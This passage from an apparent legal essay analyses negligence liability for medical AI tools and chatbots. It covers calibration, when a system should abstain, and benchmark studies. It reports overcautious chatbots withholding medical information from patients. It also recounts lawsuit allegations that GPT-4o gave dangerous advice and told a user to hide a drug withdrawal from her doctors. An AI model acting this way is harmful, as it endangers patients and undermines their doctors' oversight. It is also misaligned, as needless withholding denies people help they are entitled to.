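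Nobody can avoid every compliance error. A team that counts correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 will still leave a sponge in about one patient in 10,000, and the precautions needed to do better might not be worthwhile. Yet American courts rarely stop a jury from finding that one lapse negligent. Grady's explanation is that a court cannot easily tell whether someone's rate of lapses was reasonable. It sees the one bad count and not the thousands of good ones, so it cannot tell whether a careful or a careless team made the error.

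Jurors can be more merciful. In a 2016 California case, a driver ran a stop sign, hit another car and testified that he was "only human". The jury found for him, and the appeal court let the verdict stand. Judges occasionally show mercy too. A Georgia court refused to hold a nightclub liable after guards and police searched every customer in two stages but missed a weapon carried by the plaintiff's attacker. Grady points out that holding such a club liable for every lapse would punish it for investing in safety. Courts are less willing to accept a jury's mercy when the defendant deliberately created an obvious danger, as a New York supermarket did by storing shopping carts on top of a freezer that customers used.

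The law should arguably judge the tool as strictly as a human professional. A patient can win a negligence claim against a radiologist who missed a large bleed through a moment's inattention, even though no radiologist can concentrate perfectly all year. If the hospital replaces the radiologist with software, and the law then requires the patient to prove that a better design was possible, the next patient with the same injury will have a harder case merely because the hospital automated the work.

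But the main reason for treating a single lapse severely is absent here. A developer can run its tool on thousands of scans and count the misses, so a court does not have to judge the tool by a single error. In Grady's terms, the tool is more like a fence than a blind-spot check. It examined the three scans with the same calculation it applied to all the others, as the developer planned. A court can therefore assess that design by weighing its costs and benefits. The stricter treatment still suits the people around the tool, such as an engineer who skips a scheduled check after an update or a technician who uploads half a scan. Having to find out what was wrong with the design is still a disadvantage for the patient, but courts have a rule of evidence that may help.

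### When an accident is evidence of negligence

The rule, called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), allows jurors to infer negligence from the accident alone. Webb (2007), in *The Law of Falling Objects*, traces it to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from an upper window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the people inside had done wrong, but barrels seldom fall out of windows when people handle them carefully.

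American courts use two versions of the rule. In the older one, the plaintiff shows that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is little help in AI cases, because control does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In the newer version, the accident must be of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position. The malpractice restatement has a separate section on the rule, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*. Jurors who know about barrels may not know how often injuries follow careful surgery. *Of Surgical Sponges and Flour Barrels, and Why Medical Experts Are Needed* argues that under Pennsylvania law the plaintiff needs a medical expert even when the judge explains the rule to the jury.

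Courts apply the rule to crashes of commercial airliners, even when a plane has disappeared without trace. Grady (1994) observes in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* that they are less ready to apply it to small private planes. A likely reason is that airlines have eliminated most causes of crashes other than somebody's lapse, so lapses cause a larger share of the crashes that still happen. By that reasoning, a scanning tool that misses one bleed in 20 is more like the small plane, because its errors have many possible causes and a miss is weak evidence of any one of them.

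People often say the rule covers accidents that rarely happen without negligence, but *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* calls this wording "misleading at best". Suppose that 950 hospitals use tools from careful developers and 50 use tools from careless ones. In a year, the tool at each hospital has a 2% chance of missing an obvious bleed if its developer was careful and a 20% chance if not. Obvious misses are then rare without negligence and ten times as likely with it. Yet of the 29 hospitals where we would expect an obvious miss, 19 use tools from careful developers, because far more hospitals use those tools. Jurors need to know what share of obvious misses carelessness causes, as the newer version of the rule requires, but for a new technology there may be no good figure.

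A glaring mistake is also weaker evidence of negligence by a developer than by a radiologist. When a radiologist overlooks a large bleed, the likely explanation is inattention, because seeing it takes no unusual skill. A tool may detect faint bleeds that experts miss and still fail on a large one with an odd shape, even if its developer tested it carefully. But large bleeds are easy to collect and label, so a developer that tested thoroughly had a good chance of finding the weakness. One such miss in a year proves little, but three with the same features would justify asking the developer for an explanation.

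### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a more definite rule for AI, modelled on one in product liability, where many states accept a clear malfunction as evidence of a defect. A plaintiff who proved that a model had malfunctioned could take a negligence claim to the jury without other evidence that the developer was careless.

Courts could adopt either or both of two proposed definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it behaves much as a person might, in a way that would be a serious legal wrong if a person did it, such as a crime or a deliberate injury. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or others. A chatbot that encourages someone to commit suicide would qualify under both. A missed bleed would not qualify under the first, since overlooking something on a scan is not a crime.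 Under the second, much depends on what the developer told the hospital. The hospital knew that the tool missed 5% of bleeds, so it could not expect the tool to find every one. But if the developer claimed in its sales material that the tool reliably detected large bleeds, the three obvious misses violated a concrete expectation, while missing a faint bleed would not.

The doctrine would relieve the plaintiff of the burden of production on breach, the obligation to offer enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to consider. Meeting that burden usually takes internal documents and an expert who can interpret them. Ramakrishnan warns that independent experts may be hard to find. Many people at the organisations that test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and some probably still own shares. The organisations also depend on those companies for access.

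The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and persuade the jurors that the developer was probably negligent. The jurors could infer negligence from the malfunction but would not have to. The developer could answer with its test results and complaint records, and the jurors might decide that it had done everything reasonable. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer loses unless it proves that it was careful.

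A malfunction doctrine could be seen as strict liability under another name. Several economists said the same about *res ipsa loquitur* when Grady presented early drafts of the 1994 article. Grady replied that an airline escapes liability if it shows that it was not negligent, which would make no difference under strict liability. Ramakrishnan concedes that a malfunction doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice and that developers would have little chance of escaping liability.

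Even a small chance of avoiding liability can affect how a company behaves. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

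Another concern is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating will stop uncovering what companies did. Ramakrishnan replies that they would still have a reason to investigate, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI rushed the product to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

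These replies are persuasive only if jurors weigh the developer's evidence. If they treat every malfunction as proof of negligence, a company that tested thoroughly will pay as much as one that hardly tested, and the objection will be correct. The milder version of the doctrine is therefore easier to defend, especially for diagnostic tools. A developer can usually show what it tested, but it may be unable to prove that no reasonable test would have revealed the weakness.

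### Four questions about one error

Getting to a jury does not tell the jurors how to decide. For a single error by a tool with a good overall record, they could take four questions in order:

1. Can an engineer reproduce the error by running the same version of the tool on the same input? If not, the cause may be a damaged file, a fault in the hospital's network or, in a chatbot, random variation.
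2. Does it belong to a group of failures that the developer knew about or would have found with reasonable testing? A truly isolated failure is hard to foresee.
3. Was a safer design or an additional check available at reasonable cost when the developer or hospital had to decide? The check might be a rule for declining to answer.
4. Would that precaution probably have prevented this patient's injury?

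The engineer reruns the scan of one of the three large bleeds and gets the same low score. All three patients had bleeding on both sides of the head, and the tool seems to rely on differences between the two sides. In the developer's own test scans, it had missed 12 of 40 such bleeds, or 30%, but nobody had counted them separately. Retraining the tool with more examples would have cost $200,000 and prevented about half of these misses. If ten hospitals each have three such misses a year, retraining would prevent about 15 a year. It would then pay for itself in the first year if the average miss does more than about $13,300 of harm.

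The fourth question is harder. A precaution that prevents half of such misses has only an even chance of having prevented this one, and the patient must show that it more likely than not would have. With a human radiologist, there might be no further evidence. With software, an engineer can retrain the tool as the developer should have done and run it on the patient's scan. If the retrained tool detects the bleed, and prompt surgery would have prevented the brain damage, the developer should be liable despite the tool's good record. If it still misses the bleed, the claim about retraining probably fails, though the patient could propose another precaution, such as warning radiologists that the tool was unreliable on two-sided bleeds.

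Six of the missed bleeds were so faint that reviewers who did not know the outcome could see no blood. The engineer can reproduce these misses too, and they belong to a familiar group, because radiologists also miss bleeds like them. A claim over one of them fails at the third question, because a lower threshold would not have caught the bleed and a second reader would probably have seen nothing. Even with the lower threshold, the tool would clear about 7,600 patients a year. Scanning them all again at $500 each would cost $3.8 million to find at most ten bleeds, and would expose thousands of healthy people to radiation. If most bleeds this faint heal without treatment, leaving out the second scan is reasonable. The patient might have a better claim against the hospital if it did not tell people to return if their headaches got worse, since that advice costs almost nothing.

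The answer would be different for one of the 15 bleeds that the lower threshold would have caught. Some of those may also be so faint that a good radiologist might have missed them. But the developer could have caught them by changing a setting, and the burden of doing so was far smaller than the harm. A patient with a barely visible bleed may therefore have a stronger claim than one whose bleed was obvious.

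## Deciding whether the system should have abstained

When a tool's reading of a scan would be uncertain, the tool can pass the scan to a radiologist instead, and that might have been enough for some of the 25 patients. A patient who argues that the tool should have done this need not show that anyone could have built a more accurate one, but must show that some sign of uncertainty was available to the tool and that acting on it would have been worthwhile.

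### When an answer is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of abstaining, which includes somebody's time and any delay. Assume that a right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is then (1 − *p*) × L, and answering is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × L < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/L

If a wrong answer causes 100 units of harm and abstaining causes 5, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. At 90%, answering would cause 10 units of harm on average, twice as much as abstaining. Engineers call this a reject option, and *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites work on it from 1970. It is also Hand's formula in another form, with the harm from abstaining as the burden of the precaution and the chance that the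 answer is wrong as the probability of the accident.

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a system answers whenever its stated confidence is above 95%, but those answers are right only 80% of the time. The expected loss from each answer is then 20, four times the loss from abstaining, even though the system followed the rule. Tang and Chen compare two models that are wrong equally often, one highly confident in its mistakes and the other less confident when it is about to make one. Only the second helps a hospital decide which cases to check again. Underconfidence is also a fault, because it leads a system to send people cases it could have handled.

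### Four ways of not answering

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that research on abstention usually puts different actions under one label. The head-scan tool could ask for more information, such as a second scan if the patient moved during the first. It could refer the scan to a radiologist. Or it could simply abstain and report that it has no result. Asking makes sense when somebody can supply the missing information, and referral makes sense when the person who takes over is likely to do better. Simple abstention protects the patient only if someone notices it and looks at the scan, because otherwise the result is the same as a miss.

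Some refusals are based on policy rather than uncertainty. A chatbot may refuse to state the maximum dose of a drug, even with no real risk of error, because its developer trained it not to discuss doses. The developer can't defend that refusal by citing the risk of error, so it has to argue that even a correct answer would have been dangerous, perhaps because some users would misuse it.

### A doctor's duty to refer

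Malpractice law already requires doctors to recognise the limits of their competence. Under California's standard jury instruction, a practitioner is negligent for keeping a patient whom a reasonably careful colleague would have referred to a specialist, unless the practitioner treated the patient as well as a reasonable specialist would have. Under the same rule, the tool would need to refer only the kinds of scan that radiologists read better than it does.

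The leading English case on asking for help is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986. Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early and needed extra oxygen. A junior doctor put a catheter for monitoring his blood oxygen into a vein instead of an artery, so the readings were too low. The doctor asked a senior registrar to check the X-ray. The registrar missed the mistake and later repeated it when replacing the catheter. The baby received too much oxygen and became almost blind.

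A majority of the judges held that the standard of care depends on the post a doctor holds, so a patient is entitled to the same standard even when the doctor is still learning. The junior doctor had met that standard by asking the registrar. But the registrar had not met it, and the health authority was liable for the registrar's mistake.

By the same reasoning, a developer whose tool does a radiologist's job should not be able to excuse the tool's errors by saying that the technology is new. The case also shows a weakness of referral, since it did not make the baby any safer. A hospital that sets its tool to refer doubtful scans needs radiologists with enough time to read them properly.

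The junior doctor met the standard of care by asking when unsure. An AI system can meet it the same way only if it is unsure about the cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Referring 600 scans

Suppose the hospital spends $90,000 a year to have a radiologist fully read the 600 scans the tool is least certain about, at $150 each. Suppose also that those scans contain 15 of the 25 missed bleeds, that radiologists find 12 of the 15, and that a missed bleed does $50,000 of harm on average. The referrals then prevent $600,000 of harm a year, which is more than they cost, so failing to make them is negligent under Hand's formula.

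If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 600 scans are no better than a random 6% of the total and contain about 1.5 of the misses. Radiologists find 1.2 of these, so the referrals prevent only $60,000 of harm. The referrals cost more than that, so the hospital has no duty to make them.

The case for a duty to abstain therefore depends on whether low confidence predicts errors, though it doesn't have to predict them very well. The referrals are worth their cost if radiologists find at least 1.8 bleeds, which requires 2.25 misses among the 600 scans. The least certain 6% of scans would then have to contain 9% of the misses. A developer can check this before selling the tool by sorting old scans by confidence and counting how many of the misses are among the least certain.

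A hospital can have a duty to refer some scans without having a duty to refer many. If the hospital referred 3,000 scans instead of 600, those scans might contain 20 of the misses, and radiologists might find 16. The extra 2,400 readings would cost $360,000 but prevent only another $200,000 of harm. They would also delay readings for the patients whose scans were most doubtful.

The 15 misses in this example may well be the same 15 that the lower threshold would have caught, because a score just below the threshold is an obvious sign of doubt. The hospital would not need both precautions for the same bleeds, and lowering the threshold costs only $47,500. Referral is more useful when the score does not reflect a reason for doubt, such as a missing part of the scan or an unfamiliar scanner. Referral would probably not have helped the three patients with large bleeds on both sides of the head,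 because the tool gave wrong results with high confidence on their scans.

### How well AI systems abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra et al., 2026) tested language models on four versions of medical exam questions: the original, one with an option to abstain, one missing a detail needed for the answer, and one with both changes. It measured uncertainty using conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers large enough to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The set is larger when the model is more uncertain.

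Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing the crucial detail did, although a missing fact is a much better reason for doubt than an extra answer choice. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because the extra choice is one more answer that the set can include. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The models included GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best, and a multiple-choice exam differs from a consultation. But the study suggests that a developer can take at least one easy precaution, which is to tell a model that it may abstain.

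An AI system that is allowed to abstain may still rarely do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine AI models to mark answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, and two of the strongest never did. One likely reason is that models habitually guess, which Kalai and colleagues argue developers' tests reward. But the best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did, so rare abstention does not prove poor judgment.

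Yang and Wu gave three recent models a choice between diagnosing, asking for one more piece of information, and referring the case to a doctor. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information, without telling the models how much was missing. In 137 of the 200 cases, the models did not all choose the same action. When given all the information, Gemini diagnosed 92% of the patients, while Qwen still asked for more information about half of them. A court could not infer an industry custom on when to abstain from these results.

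For Qwen, the researchers also ran a version in which the only choices were to diagnose or abstain. Compared with that version, the extra choices eliminated 14 of Qwen's 32 wrong diagnoses, but also 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also made new errors on some cases where it had abstained or been right with only two choices. The last row of the table compares the results under the answering rule, using the earlier penalties of 100 for a wrong diagnosis and 5 for a case without one, and assuming that the doctor who takes over is right.

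| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or refer | Refer every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 | 200 |
| Total cost | 3,515 | 3,460 | 1,000 |

The extra choices made almost no difference to the total, and a drop of two wrong diagnoses could easily be chance. Referring every case would have been far better at these costs. With only two choices, Qwen was right in 77% of the cases it diagnosed, but the rule requires 95%. Qwen wasn't told what an error would cost, and in many cases it had half the information or less. But a hospital that let a model decide when to abstain could get much the same result. It would be safer for the hospital to work out its own costs and use them to set the cut-off.

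Developers can improve calibration. Tang and Chen trained two versions of a medical image model. The first wrote its answer as text, and the second assigned a probability to each option on a list. Their accuracy was similar on most tasks, but the second version's calibration error was up to ten times smaller. Their training also differed, so the output format may not explain the whole gain. If a product was released after the paper, a patient could cite this result as evidence that a better method existed.

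Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration for some patients. In the studies that Tang and Chen review, calibration varied between medical specialties. If a tool has processed 50,000 scans of adults and 200 of infants, its developer has little evidence of how far to trust its confidence on infants. The developer should check calibration separately for patients and conditions that were rare in the tool's training data, and have the tool refer those cases if there are too few to check.

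People may also respond badly when a system abstains. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians missed more after learning that a model had abstained. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". Perhaps some clinicians take an abstention to mean that there was nothing obvious to find. If this effect meant that radiologists found nine bleeds among the 600 scans instead of 12, the referrals would still prevent $450,000 of harm, five times their cost. Even so, displaying "Not read: needs a full reading" is safer than leaving the result blank.

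### The opposing duty

Abstaining can directly harm patients who can't get help elsewhere. In *Defensive AI*, David Gringras argues that companies train chatbots to withhold medical information to reduce errors, and that this exposes the companies to a different kind of claim.

The argument starts from the American rule that strangers have no duty to rescue one another. But someone who chooses to help must do so with reasonable care. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a careless helper is liable if the carelessness increases the risk of physical harm, or if the other person is harmed by relying on the help. Gringras cites *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a woman fell ill in a New York department store. The store owed her no medical care, but its staff moved her to an infirmary, where she died six hours later. If they had left her on the shop floor, a passer-by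 might have called an ambulance.

A chatbot could do something similar by giving false reassurance. In Gringras's example, a woman reports persistent headaches, worsening side vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot mentions eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot raises the possibility of a pituitary tumour and recommends an urgent scan. The reassuring answer makes the woman less likely to see a doctor than if she had received no answer.

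The duty covers only the help that someone undertook to give. A chatbot that replies "I can't assess this, but you should see a doctor today" has undertaken very little and has not reassured anyone. One that gives three paragraphs of calm, partial analysis creates a much greater legal risk. The argument is therefore against answers that look complete but leave out the most important part, rather than against abstention.

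*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios chosen because safety training was likely to get in the way of a useful answer. Twenty-two pairs of scenarios presented the same basic problem, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 for the harm its omissions might do. Across the five models with usable results, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors. The comparison excludes GPT-5.2 because it returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions.

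Claude Opus 4.6 did that scoring, although it was also one of the models being tested. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, put the gap at 0.22. For Claude's own answers, the gap was 0.65 when Claude scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. For eight of the pairs, Gringras also reports how many of the necessary steps each answer covered. The models covered 69% of the steps likely to conflict with safety training with patients and 82% with doctors. They covered 71% of the other steps with patients and 73% with doctors.

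These results are good evidence that models tell patients less, but they do not support the claim that the withholding is deterministic and built in by design, as *Defensive AI* describes it. The paired questions differed in wording and in what they requested, as well as in who was asking. The study also found no support for its prediction that models with more safety training would show a larger gap, although it tested only five models, too few to rule the prediction out.

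Giving a doctor more information than a patient is sometimes reasonable, too. In one scenario, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers, Claude refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. It did warn against stopping suddenly and suggested several ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, Claude supplied a schedule every time. The benchmark counts the answers to the patient as harmful omissions, even though ten days is too short for a safe withdrawal according to its own model answer. A careful doctor might well have told the patient much the same thing.

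The answering rule can account for both duties, because *c* includes what happens to people who get no answer. It might be 5 for a patient who can see a doctor tomorrow and 60 for one with no doctor and ten days of pills. In the second case, the system should answer if it is more than 40% likely to be right. A chatbot often has no information about which situation a user is in, but it can ask.

Whether a system should have abstained also depends on which answer the probability refers to. A chatbot may put the probability that a sudden, severe headache is a brain bleed at only 20%, but the probability that the person should go to hospital at close to 100%. It should then abstain from diagnosing the headache but still advise going to hospital. A developer that trains its model to hedge that advice because the diagnosis is uncertain has made an error that better calibration would not fix.

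### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Several plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. What follows is what they allege.

Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Winters had consulted GPT-4o for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung.

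Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from the pastor's lawyers, says the suit makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of consumer protection and privacy law. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. They also want OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (CBS, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

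The Next Web describes the Winters suit as the first of its kind, but another family had sued OpenAI in May. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* says that Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following the chatbot's advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports OpenAI's response that Nelson used an earlier version of the chatbot that is no longer available.

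The third case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. The most detailed account is an Israeli report, גואטה (2026), *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't Tell the Doctor"). Wan had lost her job at Amazon and feared that her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, was making it hard for her to find words in job interviews. GPT-4o allegedly gave her a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in 25 days, told her to hide it from her doctors, and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures. OpenAI says that this version, too, is no longer available and that ChatGPT now responds better in urgent situations. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted on 28 October that no court had tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her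 death.

The Wan case complicates the view that chatbots are simply too cautious. *IatroBench* penalizes a model for refusing to give a patient a schedule for coming off alprazolam, but Wan's parents allege that a schedule for coming off a different drug killed their daughter. In both cases, a reasonable developer would want its model to refuse to provide an unsupervised plan, while explaining the danger of stopping suddenly and helping the person reach a doctor.

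### What the claimants must prove

Winters and Wan's parents must prove the usual elements of negligence, each of which takes a particular form here.

| Element | Winters | Wan's parents |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI owed users reasonable care to avoid foreseeable physical injury | The same |
| Breach | OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps to make GPT-4o send people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor | OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps to stop GPT-4o from planning an unsupervised withdrawal |
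| Causation | He would have sought care sooner and avoided the injury, or the advice to rest caused the clot | She followed the plan, and stopping the drug led to her death |
| Damage | The embolism and its consequences | Her death |

Duty should be the easiest element to establish, since both cases involve physical injury. Both suits also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports of the Wan case. But the lack of a licence does not prove that the advice was careless.

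If courts judge the developer's conduct, as Ramakrishnan recommends, the plaintiffs need evidence of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's medical advice and what it could have done. Showing that a doctor who gave the same advice would be negligent is not enough to establish breach. Telling a patient to hide from her doctors that she planned to stop her medication might also count as a clear malfunction under Ramakrishnan's proposed doctrine.

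OpenAI's statement that its newer models respond better suggests that improvement was possible, but California's rules of evidence do not let a plaintiff use precautions taken after an injury to prove negligence. The state's courts do admit such evidence in strict liability claims, which gives Wan's parents a reason to bring product liability claims as well. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go ahead, but that early ruling does not bind California's courts.

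Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Winters has two theories. One is that ChatGPT delayed his treatment, since he says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. He would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and that the doctor would probably have found the clots in time. The other is that the advice itself caused the clots. According to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly blamed the long rest in the recliner. Under that theory, Winters would not have to prove what he would have done with better advice, but he would need medical evidence that immobility was the probable cause.

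According to Colliander (2026), in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, the medical examiner gave Wan's cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths also occur among people who take their medication, although uncontrolled seizures are a major risk factor. Similar uncertainty about causation led the House of Lords to order a new trial in *Wilsher* in 1988, because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the baby's blindness and nobody had proved that it was the actual one. Wan's parents would need to show that the withdrawal probably brought on the fatal event. The seizures she allegedly reported to ChatGPT while reducing the dose would be important evidence.

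Gringras argues that plaintiffs can often avoid the strictest test of causation. Some courts require only that a careless undertaking increased the risk of harm. Others compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery, as in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), in which a late cancer diagnosis reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The lost-chance theory may not help in the present suits, because a California appeal court rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), and the House of Lords rejected it for English law in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

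Chat transcripts give these plaintiffs an advantage because they record every word, whereas patients and doctors often disagree about what was said in a consultation. Lawyers could also put the same questions to the model as if a doctor were asking, to see what it would have disclosed. They would need access to GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

OpenAI would probably rely on its warnings that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor. Gringras expects companies to argue also that users accepted the risk and that the First Amendment protects the output as speech, but thinks all these defences face serious obstacles. The warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the only reader in that case knew within hours that the story was false. A general warning is less persuasive if the chatbot then gave one user a daily dosing plan. OpenAI could also argue that Wan was partly at fault for concealing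 the plan from her doctors, and a jury could reduce the damages for that. But if the complaint is accurate, she concealed it because ChatGPT told her to.

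## Judging the professional who followed or overrode the system

In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, no professional reviewed the chatbot's output before it reached the patient. In a hospital, a radiologist usually reviews the tool's output and can follow or override it. Since the output may be right or wrong, there are four possible cases.

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
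| The radiologist followed it | Usually no claim, because the patient got the right diagnosis | Possible claim. Would a careful radiologist have relied on the tool for this patient? |
| The radiologist overrode it | Possible claim. Did the radiologist have a good enough reason to disagree without checking further? | Usually no claim, because the radiologist prevented the harm |

The two "usually no claim" cases have exceptions. A patient harmed by careless surgery after a correct diagnosis may have a claim about the surgery. Some tools set the order in which radiologists read scans. If such a tool wrongly clears a scan, and the radiologist finds the bleed only after the scan has waited six hours at the bottom of the queue, the patient may have a claim over the delay.

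A wrong output can also be a false alarm. Some stroke patients need a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. A radiologist who follows a false alarm for bleeding may cause a patient to go without the drug and end up disabled.

A radiologist doesn't know at the time which of the four cases she is in, so a court has to ask what she had reason to believe about the output.

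### Following a wrong output

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Amelie Berz, 2026) considers a doctor who stops investigating because a diagnostic tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed the tool, relying on it is reasonable at first sight. That reliance is harder to defend if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for that kind of patient, or if it was known to give inconsistent results. The doctor must also weigh the output against the patient's history and other tests. If an error could be grave and the tool gives no discernible reason, Berz thinks the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

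Hand's formula gives a rough idea of how much checking is reasonable. At the higher threshold, the head-scan tool clears 8,575 scans a year, and 25 of them contain bleeds. Blinded reviewers could see no blood on six of those 25, so a radiologist could find at most 19. Reading every cleared scan in full, at $150 each, would cost about $1.29 million. If each missed bleed causes $50,000 of harm, this would prevent at most $950,000 of harm. On these figures, the radiologist need not read every cleared scan in full.

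But a quick look at each scan would cost perhaps $5, or about $43,000 a year in total, and should catch at least the three large bleeds, which cause $150,000 of harm. A radiologist who signed off those scans without looking at them was negligent, whatever the tool's record. A full reading is also worthwhile when its chance of finding a missed bleed is above 0.3%, which is the $150 cost of the reading divided by the $50,000 of harm from a missed bleed. The average chance for cleared scans is about 0.2%, but if a sudden, severe headache makes a missed bleed four times as likely, the chance is about 0.9%, and the patient should get the full reading.

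Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* suggests that using AI may be more like referring a patient to a specialist than supervising a junior doctor. A family doctor who makes a sensible referral is not normally responsible for the specialist's mistake. The comparison suits an emergency doctor who cannot read head scans well, but suits a radiologist less, since they are the specialist.

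If the clinician reasonably relied on the tool, the claim against the clinician fails. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that the patient may then have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier. An English hospital trust that has to pay because of its own duty to the patient can seek a contribution from a developer at fault, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains.

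### Overriding a correct output

A radiologist who dismisses the tool's flag is often right. The tool flags 1,425 scans a year, of which 950 are false alarms, so a flagged scan has only a one-in-three chance of showing a bleed. But suppose radiologists miss 8% of the flagged bleeds and correctly clear 97% of the flagged healthy scans, the rates assumed earlier for radiologists working alone. Each year they would then dismiss 38 real bleeds along with about 920 false alarms, so roughly one in 25 dismissed scans would show a bleed.

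The expected harm from dismissing a flag is therefore about $2,000, while a repeat scan costs $500 and a colleague's reading $150. On these assumptions, a radiologist who disagrees with the tool should usually get a further check before sending the patient home. The flag should also make the radiologist look harder. If that cut the share of flagged bleeds they miss from 8% to 2%, the expected harm would fall to about $500, and the repeat scan would barely be worth its cost.

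A court would ask whether the radiologist examined the area the tool had marked and had a specific reason for disagreeing, such as a calcium deposit visible on last year's scan. A general belief that the tool raises too many false alarms is a weak reason, because it could equally be used to dismiss any correct flag.

### Is there a duty to use AI, or to obey it?

Berz argues that doctors have no duty to use a system or follow its advice merely because it performs better statistically. Good test results may not carry over to a particular hospital's patients, and the safety marks a system needs before it can be sold give doctors less assurance than a drug's trials do. Berz points to research in which hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A model that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor being sued. It may also help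 most patients while putting members of a minority at greater risk because few people like them appear in its training data.

Under Berz's framework, doctors have a duty to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed its intended uses, the source of its data and its limits. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who does not use the tool must explain why. Berz would accept as a reason that the tool was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the tool was not designed for the case, but not that the doctor felt uneasy about the tool.

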